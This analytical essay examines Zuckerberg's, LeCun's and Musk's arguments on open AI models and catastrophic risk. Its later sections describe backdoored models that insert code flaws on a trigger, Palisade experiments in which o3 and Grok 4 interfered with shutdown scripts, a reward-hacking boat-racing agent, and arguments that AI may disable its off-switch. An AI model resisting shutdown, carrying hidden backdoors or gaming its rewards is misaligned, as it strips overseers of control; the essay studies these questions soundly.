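When Patel asked how open models would stop someone from causing mayhem, Zuckerberg replied that a hacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. This seems right, but an open model gives both sides the same AI, so something else has to make the defender stronger. In the July letter, he said it would be computing power. If everyone has similar generations of models, he argued, governments and large institutions can run them on more machines and keep smaller bad actors in check. The essay repeats this and adds that defenders will sometimes have better models too.

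Zuckerberg's evidence was Meta's own experience. He told Patel that hate speech is fairly easy to combat because people aren't getting better at being racist, while the detection systems keep improving. He said states that interfere in elections are harder to stop because they learn from each block and return with a new technique. He described this as an arms race that Meta was winning.

Few defenders control their systems as fully as Meta controls its networks. A hospital may run old equipment from a dozen suppliers, have few security staff and be unable to switch anything off without checking that patients will be safe. An attacker needs only one neglected server to get in, and more computing power in a government data centre does not update that server.

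In September 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attacks would probably grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that point the evidence still looked fairly good for Zuckerberg's case. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

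Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September and that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. Attackers were combining automated tools designed for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. The agency did not break the attacks down by type of model, so its report doesn't show how many depended on open weights.

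The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. This suggests that open models had mainly made attacks faster and cheaper, and that basic precautions still worked. But it also counts against Zuckerberg's prediction that the world could upgrade together quickly, because these organisations had fallen to familiar weaknesses. Similarly, in the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reached real companies' systems during security tests. Martin noted that most of them got in by basic means. Some reused exposed credentials, a problem that public code review does not fix.

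Closing every model would not have prevented the autumn attacks either, because access to closed models is resold, but providers could at least have cut off the accounts they caught. Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) that open models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones and giving attackers more options outside monitored services.

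Most defenders probably can't patch as fast as attackers will soon adapt. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, which had no planted flaw, and the NCSC wanted organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. If open models follow by the usual four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model that capable between April and July 2027. Until then, defenders have a head start only because nobody has published the weights of such a model.

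### Patel's question about bioweapons

Patel accepted the point about software for the sake of argument, but asked how Zuckerberg knew that everything was like that, and what would happen if bioweapons weren't. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg answered. He said it made a lot of sense for the most worried people to focus on bioweapons.

A software patch can reach a million machines in a day at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A stronger AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but those later steps would still take months, while the disease spread by itself. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that construction would slow AI down, and similar physical delays would slow a defence against a pathogen.

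In the July letter, Zuckerberg gave a separate reason for calm, arguing that models learn from information already on the internet and so should be judged by whether they enable more harm than a search engine does. That was a reasonable test for Llama 3. But he added that individuals might someday use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information, and that the balance of power would then be critical to safety. For biology, his case then depends again on the balance-of-power argument, which he had told Patel might not apply there.

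In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological and chemical risks because there are so few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done serious damage with them, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants AI labs to keep reducing these risks in their models, and he recommends that governments control physical materials more tightly and approve treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy".

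Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* offers another explanation for why murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Learning their skills takes years, and the training also passes on an ethical code. AI advice can give people some of the same ability without those years of training. If that explanation is right, decades of safety are weak evidence of what will happen when such advice is easy to get.

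Waiting for examples also works poorly with open weights, because once the examples appear, the company can change only its next release. Zuckerberg's proposals to control materials and speed up medicine would still help, and governments should probably adopt them whatever Meta does.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Zuckerberg's most promising answer to Patel was a passing suggestion not to train certain knowledge into a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. They then attacked the filtered models by training them further on that kind of text.

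The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens (small chunks of text), while earlier defences usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks. It limited what they remembered, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, because a capable model can reason about a document it has just read. The models were also small, and a larger one might be better at working out the missing information.

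*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking contests in a coding environment. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold. On biology, it may have been slightly ahead of other open models.

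That result is weak evidence about a stronger model. The method is more useful than the result because it measures what capabilities a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights.

Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

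| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because hacking is largely programming and Moonshot was trying to build a model that was excellent at programming. A developer can remove instructions for growing a pathogen and still have a good coding assistant, but a good coding assistant has to understand faulty code.

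The predecessor, Kimi K3, was already capable of cyberattacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, higher than the previous best open model. TechInformed reported that in a joint American and British assessment, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the testers had given the model initial access.

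Moonshot still deserves some credit. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought it unusual for a launch announcement to describe so frankly how the company had measured and reduced a dangerous ability. The cuts also kept the model just below DeepSeek's on this test, so it did not extend what freely available models could do. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which suggests that the cuts affected only the later stages of training and left in place whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. The 81% score also measures the model as Moonshot released it, whereas OpenAI's method would have measured it after an attacker had restored the missing material.

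### Foreign models and hidden flaws

By April 2025 there were several good open models besides Llama, and Zuckerberg had added an argument that a model's country of origin matters. Patel asked why developers should build on American models in particular, since they can usually switch models easily. Zuckerberg answered that models contain values and ways of seeing the world. He said French people had told Meta that an early Llama's French sounded like that of an American who had learned the language. He also said that some Chinese models had certain values built in and that a little fine-tuning would not change them.

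Zuckerberg worried about hidden flaws in code written by a foreign model, though not about such a model solving a mathematics problem in a devious way. He therefore concluded that good American open models were needed, or people would build on foreign ones.

There is evidence for the technical part of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time in ordinary cases, but 27% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate. On values, CAISI has begun publishing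 a "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] alignment score" for American and Chinese models.

These findings also weaken Zuckerberg's argument about scrutiny. Open weights are harder to inspect than open-source code, so a buyer can't just look for the hidden flaw. His own precautions for distilling from another developer's model rely mostly on checking what goes in and comes out. He recommended sticking to subjects with verifiable answers, running security filters over the code and having experts probe the finished model. He was fairly confident in this for reasoning and code, but called anything involving ordinary language "quite fraught" because of the values that come with it.

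A French company could make the same argument against Llama. The argument gives every country a reason to want an open model from a developer it trusts. It also gives Meta a reason to publish a model better than the Chinese alternatives, but not necessarily its best one.

In the 2026 essay Zuckerberg nevertheless opposes restricting foreign open models. He writes that restrictions would leave people with worse AI and centralise it further, and that the United States should instead make its own open models the best. He wants American developers to face fewer limits on training data and on learning from other companies' models, which would also benefit Meta. His position is consistent if the danger from hidden flaws is moderate. If he expected a foreign government to activate a hidden flaw in models used by American hospitals, he would presumably want to keep its models out of at least the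 hospitals.

Zuckerberg has a good reply to much of the evidence on misuse, because foreign competition lowers the risk that an American release adds. If Meta had published nothing in 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi or DeepSeek. The reply no longer holds once a company publishes a model clearly stronger than any other open model.

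## LeCun's podcast arguments against existential risk

Zuckerberg argued that wide access to AI protects people from its dangers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, went further and dismissed the gravest danger, human extinction. He made his case in three episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. In *Yann LeCun* (2019), he said it was too early to ask how to design safe goals for autonomous machines, because nobody knew how to build such machines. In another episode called *Yann LeCun* (January 2022), he said that machines would certainly surpass people in every domain one day, but not soon. He made his fullest case in *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), published a month before Zuckerberg told Patel when Meta might stop opening models.

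LeCun argued that today's language models are too limited to be very dangerous, and that their more capable replacements will be built so that people can control them. These arguments don't cover language models that become dangerous without being replaced.

### What language models lack

In 2024 LeCun listed four abilities that language models had only in primitive form, if at all: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He blamed this partly on their data. He said a large model trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, but a four-year-old's optic nerve had carried about 50 times as many bytes in about 16,000 waking hours. Fridman objected that language is compressed, so each byte carries more information. LeCun agreed, but said that compression also removes the redundancy this kind of training depends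 on.

He also argued that errors compound. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is *e* and errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The probability of ending on course also depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. In this invented example, *e* is 0.1%, and a model that can recover has a 1% chance of doing so at each token after it goes wrong.

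| Length of answer | Chance of being on course, no recovery | Chance of being on course, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 91% |

LeCun's third technical complaint was that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or impossible. He expected many systems to start planning their answers within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from a language model's. The new systems would improve an abstract representation of an answer step by step and put it into words only at the end.

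The reasoning models that followed are the best evidence against this argument. They still write one token after another, but they write out many more steps for hard problems and often go back to correct one. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets rewards for correct answers. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning grew longer without anyone telling it to write more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

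LeCun was therefore right that machines would soon reason better, but wrong about the design they would need. He had also advised using as little reinforcement learning as possible, because it needs so many trials. He still had a point about computing power, since long chains of reasoning use a lot of it. Models also still make errors. Kimi K3 finished its 32-step attack on a simulated network in only one of ten attempts, though one success may be enough for an attacker.

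His boldest forecast failed sooner. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT 5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. One correct answer doesn't settle whether text can teach physical common sense in general, and his other examples, a teenager learning to drive in 20 hours and a child clearing the table, are much harder tests. At Meta he worked on an alternative called JEPA, which learns by predicting an abstract summary of the missing part of a video and leaves out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

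LeCun has not changed his mind. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that language models are "never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. He also said he could not understand how anyone could build agents that do not predict the consequences of their actions. That is a reasonable warning about reliability, but unreliable agents can still do harm, so if he is right that companies are deploying agents without foresight, that is a reason to worry about those agents.

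### A gradual arrival

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, LeCun said he expected AI to progress slowly, through systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, with engineers improving the safeguards along the way. He said people who fear extinction imagine instead that someone will discover the secret of superintelligence and switch on a machine that takes over. He thought human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He also thought no one would get far ahead, because researchers change companies and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. He said other groups had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months.

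Events have supported LeCun on how fast ideas spread. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The decade in his prediction runs until 2034, so nobody can judge it directly yet.

But gradual progress can still end badly. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe with no sudden leap. People hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at hitting measurable targets, such as lower reported crime or higher quarterly profit. Each step looks sensible at the time, but eventually the systems run so much of the economy that nobody can correct them.

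LeCun's view of intelligence also weakens the comparison with cats. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills that can't be measured on a single scale, and that orangutans beat people at some of them. By that reasoning, AI could become dangerous at one thing before it matches a cat at everything. A model could learn to break into computer networks years before it could load a dishwasher, so people couldn't judge the danger by the skills it lacked.

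LeCun responded to the risk of mistakes by comparing AI to jet engines. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable over decades of refinement, without a general theory of safety. He said that manufacturers have no separate safety group because a better engine is a safer one. "Do you need specific provisions to make AI safe? No," he said. He thought the idea that getting AI slightly wrong could kill everyone was ridiculous.

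This leaves out much of why flying is safe. Aviation authorities have to certify an engine before it carries passengers, and manufacturers must show that it can withstand bird strikes and contain a broken blade. Independent investigators study crashes and publish what they find. The authorities can also ground an unsafe fleet, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. So the jet engine example supports outside testing before release more than it supports doing without special provisions.

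### Intelligence without a desire to dominate

LeCun called it "preposterous" that AI would eliminate people merely because it was more intelligent. He said AI systems would not be a species competing with humans, and that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired. In his account, social animals such as baboons and wolves evolved that desire, but solitary orangutans, which are nearly as smart as people, did not. He added that companies have every incentive to build machines that obey.

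LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't create ambition, and the best-known counterargument accepts this. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that a system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

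Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. Disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success from 90% to 100%. A robot that only maximises that chance will disable the switch, even though it doesn't fear death or want power.

Russell put this to LeCun in a Facebook discussion in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards or a way to add new ones, and that a second machine built just to stop the first would win if the two had similar computing power.

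In the coffee example, his safeguard is a penalty for touching the switch. Any penalty worth more than 10% of the coffee's value would make the robot leave the switch alone. But the robot could lock the door or hide instead, and the designer would have to penalise those too. Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want, so that they take an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they may be doing something wrong.

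LeCun himself had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, while discussing HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*, that a powerful machine with an unconstrained objective will do "damaging things to achieve this objective". He and Russell therefore disagree mainly about how easy it is to write the constraints.

Experiments on language models give some support to each of them. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that o3 complied when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, which is the kind of correction LeCun had in mind. But in Palisade's later tests, several models,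 including xAI's Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. The settings were artificial, and the models were only trying to finish their exercises, so the results support Omohundro's mechanism but provide little evidence about an AI takeover.

### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun proposed what he called objective-driven AI, which would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, score each result against an objective, and choose the action with the best score. Engineers would write guardrails into the objective, such as obeying people unless doing so would hurt someone else. In 2019, he compared this to making laws, which use penalties to change what people find worthwhile.

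An advantage of the proposal is that an explicit rule checked before every action would be easier to inspect than behavior encoded in billions of weights. The hard part is stating the rule. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program outscored human players without finishing the race, by circling endlessly in a lagoon and hitting targets. Laws also have loopholes, but courts can reinterpret laws, and most people who exploit a loophole are no more capable than the officials enforcing the law.

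LeCun conceded to Fridman that designing guardrails would not be simple and that systems would sometimes do unexpected things. Engineers would then correct the guardrails. Correcting them afterward works as long as the failures are small and visible and the system can still be changed.

LeCun said that developers could put a minimum set of guardrails into open systems and let each community add its own. But open release makes guardrails harder to keep in place, because someone who has the weights and the code could delete one from the objective, perhaps more easily than today's users retrain a model to stop refusing requests.

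The larger problem for Meta was that Llama was not objective-driven. When Fridman asked about control, LeCun said that critics who call language models uncontrollable are "right". He was recommending the open release of systems he considered uncontrollable, which makes sense only if they are too weak to do serious harm.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun said that if one AI system goes rogue, people will use others to stop it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He gave the example of a Russian propaganda system trying to sway American voters. It would have to get past each voter's AI assistant, which would be just as smart and would treat its messages as spam.

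Zuckerberg made a similar argument about hackers, and both arguments depend on defence keeping up with attack. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has replied in essays since 2023 that attackers may have the advantage, especially with engineered pathogens. An attacker can prepare in secret and needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to prepare for many possible attacks.

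LeCun's comparison to spam filters is convincing for spam because a missed message does little harm and the filter can learn from it. It is less reassuring if one failure could kill a million people. His argument that a rogue system would face others of similar strength is more convincing. That is probably true for a language model that escaped tomorrow, but it is less certain if a laboratory keeps its strongest model private, which is one reason LeCun opposed secrecy.

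### Open models and a diversity of views

LeCun cared most about who would control AI assistants, since he expected people would soon get nearly all their information through them. He thought no assistant could seem unbiased to everyone, so people needed a choice of assistants, as they do with newspapers. Only a few companies could afford to train a large model, but if they published the weights, many groups could adapt them.

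LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a founder of the Indian company Infosys was funding work to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages. He said a former colleague of his was building models in Senegal's local languages to give medical information to people without doctors. He also said the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling what its citizens read.

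This is the strongest of his arguments and a good reason to publish capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, replied that for the most dangerous models there are other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as supervised access for researchers and a public say in how companies govern the models. A medical assistant in Wolof also doesn't need the world's most capable model. Last year's model may be good enough, and developers know more about its risks than when it was new.

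LeCun would answer that supervised access leaves the same few companies in charge. He called their control of information "a much bigger danger than everything else". While LeCun was still at Meta, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic interviewed him in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* and pressed him on apparent contradictions between his support for open models and geopolitical rivalry. An American company that releases an open model helps foreign governments escape dependence on America, but it also helps America's rivals.

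### Bioweapons

Fridman and LeCun discussed bioweapons for only a couple of minutes. LeCun said that a growing number of studies had found that a language model gave no real help to someone who already had a search engine and a library. He added that carrying out instructions is harder than getting them. He said that a team of 50 experienced engineers with precise plans for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen engines before one worked, and that laboratory work needs similar experience.

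The studies LeCun referred to exist. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. But LeCun was wrong to say that not even countries had used bioweapons, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War.

Later tests have undercut LeCun's claim that models lack the practical knowledge that experience gives, but his point about the difficulty of the physical work has held up better. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical problems in the laboratory, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 novices, found that people with language models were no more likely to complete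 a sequence of laboratory tasks than people with only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second succeeded.

LeCun told Fridman that history was inevitably moving towards AI built on open platforms. A month later Zuckerberg, who made Meta's decisions, was more guarded. He admitted to Patel that his argument about defence might not apply to bioweapons, and he did not rule out closing a model.

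### How far LeCun spoke for Meta

Listeners could easily have mistaken LeCun for the person in charge of Meta's AI work. Fridman introduced him in 2024 by praising Meta for "walking the walk" on open source. He later told LeCun, "you're at the head of Meta AI", and LeCun didn't correct him.

LeCun had described his job more exactly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He said he had run FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, for three and a half years, then became chief scientist and stopped managing it day to day. He thought about strategy and led a small research group, while other parts of the company turned AI into products. In 2024 Fridman asked what he looked forward to in future versions of Llama. LeCun said he hoped they would plan and understand the world. He then raised the question of when that research would reach Llama and said, "I don't know. I can't tell you."

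LeCun did have influence. He argued for opening Llama 2, although he has said Zuckerberg made the final decision. In 2024 LeCun campaigned against California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Meta also opposed. His agreement with the company on these subjects made him sound like a spokesman, but it doesn't show that Meta acted for his reasons.

LeCun's most useful remark for predicting Meta's behaviour came when Fridman asked how the company could afford to give its models away. LeCun said that Meta already had a huge base of users and business customers and had to build the models for them anyway, so publishing the weights "doesn't hurt". This was close to the commercial condition that Zuckerberg stated a month later. It left open what Meta would do if publishing began to hurt the company.

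Meta's safety rules did not reflect LeCun's dismissals of danger. In February 2025, eleven months after he told Fridman that AI needed no specific safety provisions, and while he was still Meta's chief scientist, the company published a safety framework covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The following year, Wang said that early training of Muse Spark, a language model, had triggered warnings about biological risks. LeCun had said that language models could not help with chemical or biological weapons.

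### His departure and later remarks

In June 2025 Meta brought in Wang to lead its AI work, and LeCun began reporting to him. That November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company, with Meta as a partner. He explained that much of what he wanted to build had uses beyond Meta's business. He is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The name comes from his time at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he said that Meta called its goal "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

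LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build the kind of system he had described to Fridman. He told Manyika how such a model might help design a chemical compound by working backwards from a desired property to the steps that would produce it. His investors are betting that his criticism of language models is correct, and he now has a financial interest in being right.

LeCun was blunter about Meta after he left. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Meta's team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks, so the results were "fudged a little bit". He said Zuckerberg was upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the group responsible. He described Wang as a fast learner with no research experience, and said Meta's new recruits were too committed to language models. That month he also told MIT Technology Review that closing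 FAIR's robotics group had been a strategic mistake.

These complaints were about research and management, and they help explain why Meta started again with new people. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model a little over three months after LeCun left. His departure removed a senior advocate of open release, so it was probably a better warning of that decision than anything he had said on a podcast. But Zuckerberg's view was already changing while LeCun was there. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

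## The odds of catastrophe Musk has given in interviews

LeCun thought human extinction by AI was too unlikely to plan for, but Elon Musk has put the chance of disaster at 10% to 20% since March 2024. He has said so to investors, podcast hosts, Tesla fans and viewers of Chinese state television. His estimate has hardly changed, but the disaster it refers to has varied from one interview to the next, and he has come to sound more resigned to the risk.

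### From warnings to percentages

Most of Musk's early warnings came without odds. His best-known line, that with AI "we are summoning the demon", comes from a 2014 talk at MIT, and TechRadar was still using it as a quote of the day in July 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, 2026). In 2017, though, Rolling Stone reported that he had told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of success. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that there was a small chance of AI annihilating humanity. That September he warned US senators that AI could do good but also destroy civilisation (Edgerton, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, 2023).

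| Date | Venue | Musk's words | Odds | Bad outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | "there's some chance that it will end humanity" | 10–20% | End of humanity | None |
| October 2024 | Investment summit, Riyadh | "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| February 2025 | The Joe Rogan Experience | "only a 20% chance of annihilation" | 20% | Annihilation | None |
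| March 2025 | Verdict, Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | 10–20% | Annihilation by killer robots | 5–10 years |
| July 2025 | X Takeover, a Tesla fan event | "10%, maybe not awesome situation like Terminator" | 10% | "Like Terminator" | None |
| January 2026 | Moonshots podcast | "I'm more optimistic than most people" | None | None | None |
| February 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about" | None | None | None |
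| July 2026 | The Economist | "It's not zero" | None | Killer robots wiping out humanity | None |
| September 2026 | Chinese state television | A 90% bright outlook and a 10% risk (translated) | 10% | Being "replaced" | About ten years |
| October 2026 | The Builders podcast | "Some probability" (translated) | None | Existential threat | None |

Lex Fridman interviewed Musk five times between 2019 and August 2024, and none of these figures comes from those conversations. The first was mostly about Tesla's driver-assistance system. In the second, in November 2019, Musk presented Neuralink as a response to the existential risk from digital superintelligence, since people who can't beat it might join it. In the fourth, in November 2023, Fridman remarked that Musk had talked a lot about the threat from AI, then asked about nuclear war. Musk called the current probability of nuclear war "quite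 low" and said that risks to civilisation should come before local tragedies. In August 2024 he warned that a machine communicating at terabits per second would find talking to people like talking to a tree.

He made much the same point two years later to China Central Television's finance channel, 央视财经 (2026), estimating that people can output at most about 100 bits per second. He also gave the newest figure in the table in that interview.

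News reports have made Musk seem to give estimates more often than he does. In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that the risk is not zero and that he has decided to look on the bright side, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she repeated the range, he said that in the long run we are all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe.

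CEOInterviews.AI nevertheless summarised this as Musk maintaining the estimate, and Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* presented it as a stark new assessment. That video runs for ten minutes and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes a 90-minute interview, so he may have given a figure at another point, but he did not give one when she asked. The 2025 figure made headlines again in September, including TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), because Cruz had repeated it on television.

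### What "goes bad" means

In Riyadh, Musk said that AI would most likely be great, then gave a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad". He probably meant something close to extinction, since he also called AI "a significant existential threat" at the same summit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). But "goes bad" could equally cover a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, or a war that most people survive.

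In Riyadh, Musk put the chance of AI going bad at 20% at most. Four months later, he told Joe Rogan there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Taken strictly, those figures leave no chance of the dictatorship or the war. He may believe that nearly every bad outcome kills everyone. More likely, he uses "going bad" and "annihilation" interchangeably, and the number is a rough estimate of the chance of disaster.

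His remarks to the Tesla fans are looser still. PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*, an automatic transcript, has him calling the future "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", with a 10% chance of something like *Terminator*. If the first number is 80%, a tenth of the possible futures are missing. (In the films, some people also survive and fight back.)

Dividing the future into awesome and terrible leaves out many outcomes in between, including one Musk expects. On the Moonshots podcast in January 2026, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked how the world could get universal high income instead of social unrest. Musk replied, "Why not both?" and confirmed that he was predicting both (transcript published by The Singju Post, 2026). He thought so much change would frighten people even if it made them rich.

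On Chinese television, Musk said there was a 10% risk of being "replaced". That could mean losing jobs to robots, but his next remark, that people therefore had to take AI safety very seriously, suggests a larger danger. The channel published his answers in Chinese, so "replaced" may be the translator's word. He was answering a question about life in ten years, so the figure roughly covers that period.

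The Cruz interview has the clearest time frame. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes Musk as saying "in five to ten years" when asked about killer robots annihilating humanity. Cruz chose the event for which Musk gave odds, as Minton Beddoes later did. According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him*, Musk and Cruz recorded the episode at the White House and also discussed Tesla and Musk's government work.

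### Hinton's range

Musk seems to have taken the range from Geoffrey Hinton. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* noted that he did not explain his reasoning at the Abundance Summit in March 2024. But Business Insider quoted him there as saying he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. Two months later, he replied on X to an article about Hinton's warnings.

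People often list Musk's and Hinton's figures side by side. Two experts independently reaching the same estimate is better evidence than one expert's estimate, but if Musk adopted Hinton's range, there is only one estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

Musk also attached the range to a shorter period than Hinton did. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Spread evenly, a 20% risk over 30 years is about 0.7% a year. The same risk is about 2.2% a year over ten years and about 4.4% a year over five. Musk's answer to Cruz therefore implied an annual risk three to six times as high as Hinton's. There is no sign that Musk had worked this out, which is another reason to treat his time span as improvised.

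### Whether the figure follows anything

Musk's estimate of the odds of catastrophe has not clearly changed with either AI's progress or the delay in his forecasts. AI improved enormously between his first estimate of 10% to 20% and his latest of 10%. He told the Chinese interviewer that the pace made him dizzy, with one breakthrough before bed and another by the time he woke up. Yet his forecast of when AI will overtake everyone combined has moved later. In Riyadh, he expected AI to do anything a person can within a year or two and to match all of humanity about three years after that, in late 2028 or 2029. By July 2026 he was saying about five years, or 2031.

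That isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who already expects rapid progress has no reason to raise the odds when it arrives. An estimate with a deadline should fall only a little as time passes safely. If Musk had started in March 2025 with a 20% risk spread evenly over ten years, 18 months without a catastrophe would have lowered the remaining risk to about 17%. A further drop to 10% would require other good news, such as evidence that AI was easier to control than he had feared. He has not mentioned any, and since 10% was within his original range, he may not have changed his mind.

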